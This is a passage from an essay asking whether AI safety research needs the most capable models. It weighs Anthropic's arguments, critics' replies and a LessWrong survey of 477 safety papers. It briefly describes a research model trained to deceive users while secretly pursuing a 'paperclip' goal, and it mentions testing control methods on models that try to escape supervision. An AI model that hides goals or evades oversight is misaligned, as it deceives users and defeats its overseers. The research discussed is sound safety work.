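None of this shows that people must build intelligence to understand it, so the agriculture analogy still holds as an argument about what people can know. But because understanding intelligence can help people build it, researchers have reason to be careful about which discoveries they pursue and publish, as plant scientists seldom needed to be.

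### Failures that nobody can replant

In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the maize crop in the United States. Most of the country's maize had inherited a trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce but also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. Within a couple of years, seed companies had replaced the vulnerable varieties. Crop failures can be far worse. About a million people died in the Irish famine after blight struck the potatoes in 1845. But in both cases people were left who could find out what had gone wrong and plant something else.

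Some researchers expect a failure with very capable AI to be permanent. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, sees a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. Others consider such fears far-fetched. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Olson that bottlenecks would take years to overcome and that AI agents wouldn't become that much better than people.

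If Hubinger is even roughly right, this difference is a strong reason not to build the most capable systems yet. It has little to do with whether people could understand intelligence without building it, but it makes learning by building less attractive, because trial and error works only if the experimenters survive their errors. Lawes and Gilbert could leave a strip of wheat unfertilized for decades to see what happened, but nobody could run the equivalent experiment with an AI system able to kill everyone.

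### Does safety research need the most capable models?

Some AI companies draw the opposite conclusion from the danger, arguing that researchers can make advanced AI safe only by working on it directly. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave this as a major reason for the company's existence. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Amodei said that finding out what the dangers are is "an empirical question", which requires building and studying powerful systems. This argument also treats building AI as necessary, but it is narrower than the 2014 assumption because it concerns how to make AI systems safe, not what intelligence is.

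A 2023 project shows why the argument is appealing. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, Hubinger was training a version of Claude to deceive its users. It would claim to have an ordinary aim, such as giving helpful answers, while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether the usual training methods would remove the deception, and they needed a deceptive model to test this.

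In September 2026 Amodei combined the latest version of the argument with a call to slow down. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and thinks that spending an extra year or two on safety before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

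In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei adds that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which its rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He still rejects stopping because he thinks it would be infeasible, would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

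Olson calls this case circular because Anthropic gives the danger it warns about as its reason for building AI. That is a little unfair, since a company could consistently believe that others will build advanced AI anyway and that it can make the result safer. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to both superintelligence and better safety practices encourages its rivals to do both, which makes things worse overall if even the best practices are inadequate.

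The same critic notes that a company doesn't have to be in the lead to influence others, as Amodei accepts. This is in tension with Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes in a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that there should be an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on building more powerful AI.

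*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, tests the claim about research directly. Its author had an AI model judge how far the main result of each of 477 papers and posts on AI safety, published between 2019 and 2025, had depended on the most capable models of the time:

| How far the main result depended on the most capable models | All 477 works | The 96 most cited |
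|---|---|---|
| It needed no model, or weaker ones were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| It needed the most capable models | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Only 13 of the 477 fell into the last group. The model's labels matched the author's hand labels on five of ten works and were one level off on the other five, though none of the disagreements involved the last group. Even with instructions written to favour the companies' view, the model put only 5 of a sample of 100 works in that group. A more serious limitation is that the data leave out unpublished research inside the companies, where dependence on the newest models is probably greatest.

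The results are strong evidence that most published safety research could have been done without the newest models. But they don't show that it could have been done if nobody had built capable models. A model that counted as weak in 2024 might have been among the best two years earlier. Safety researchers often used systems slightly less advanced than the leading companies' newest models, and those systems existed because these companies, or others like them, had worked to make models more capable.

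Amodei's own comparison with bacteria also raises a difficulty for the older version of the argument. If researchers could learn so little about the dangers from the models of 2023, the need to study those dangers was a weak reason to build those models and could only have been a reason to build their successors. And if current models are an almost endless source of insight, researchers have plenty to study without more capable ones. A moratorium like Krueger's would still let them experiment on every model that already exists.

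Researchers who worked only with weaker systems would lose the chance to study behaviour that appears only in more capable ones. For instance, they can't properly test a method for controlling a model that tries to escape supervision if the model is too weak to have any chance of succeeding. The companies' argument for building more capable systems is strongest for this kind of research, but a failed experiment on a model capable of escaping could also do the most harm.
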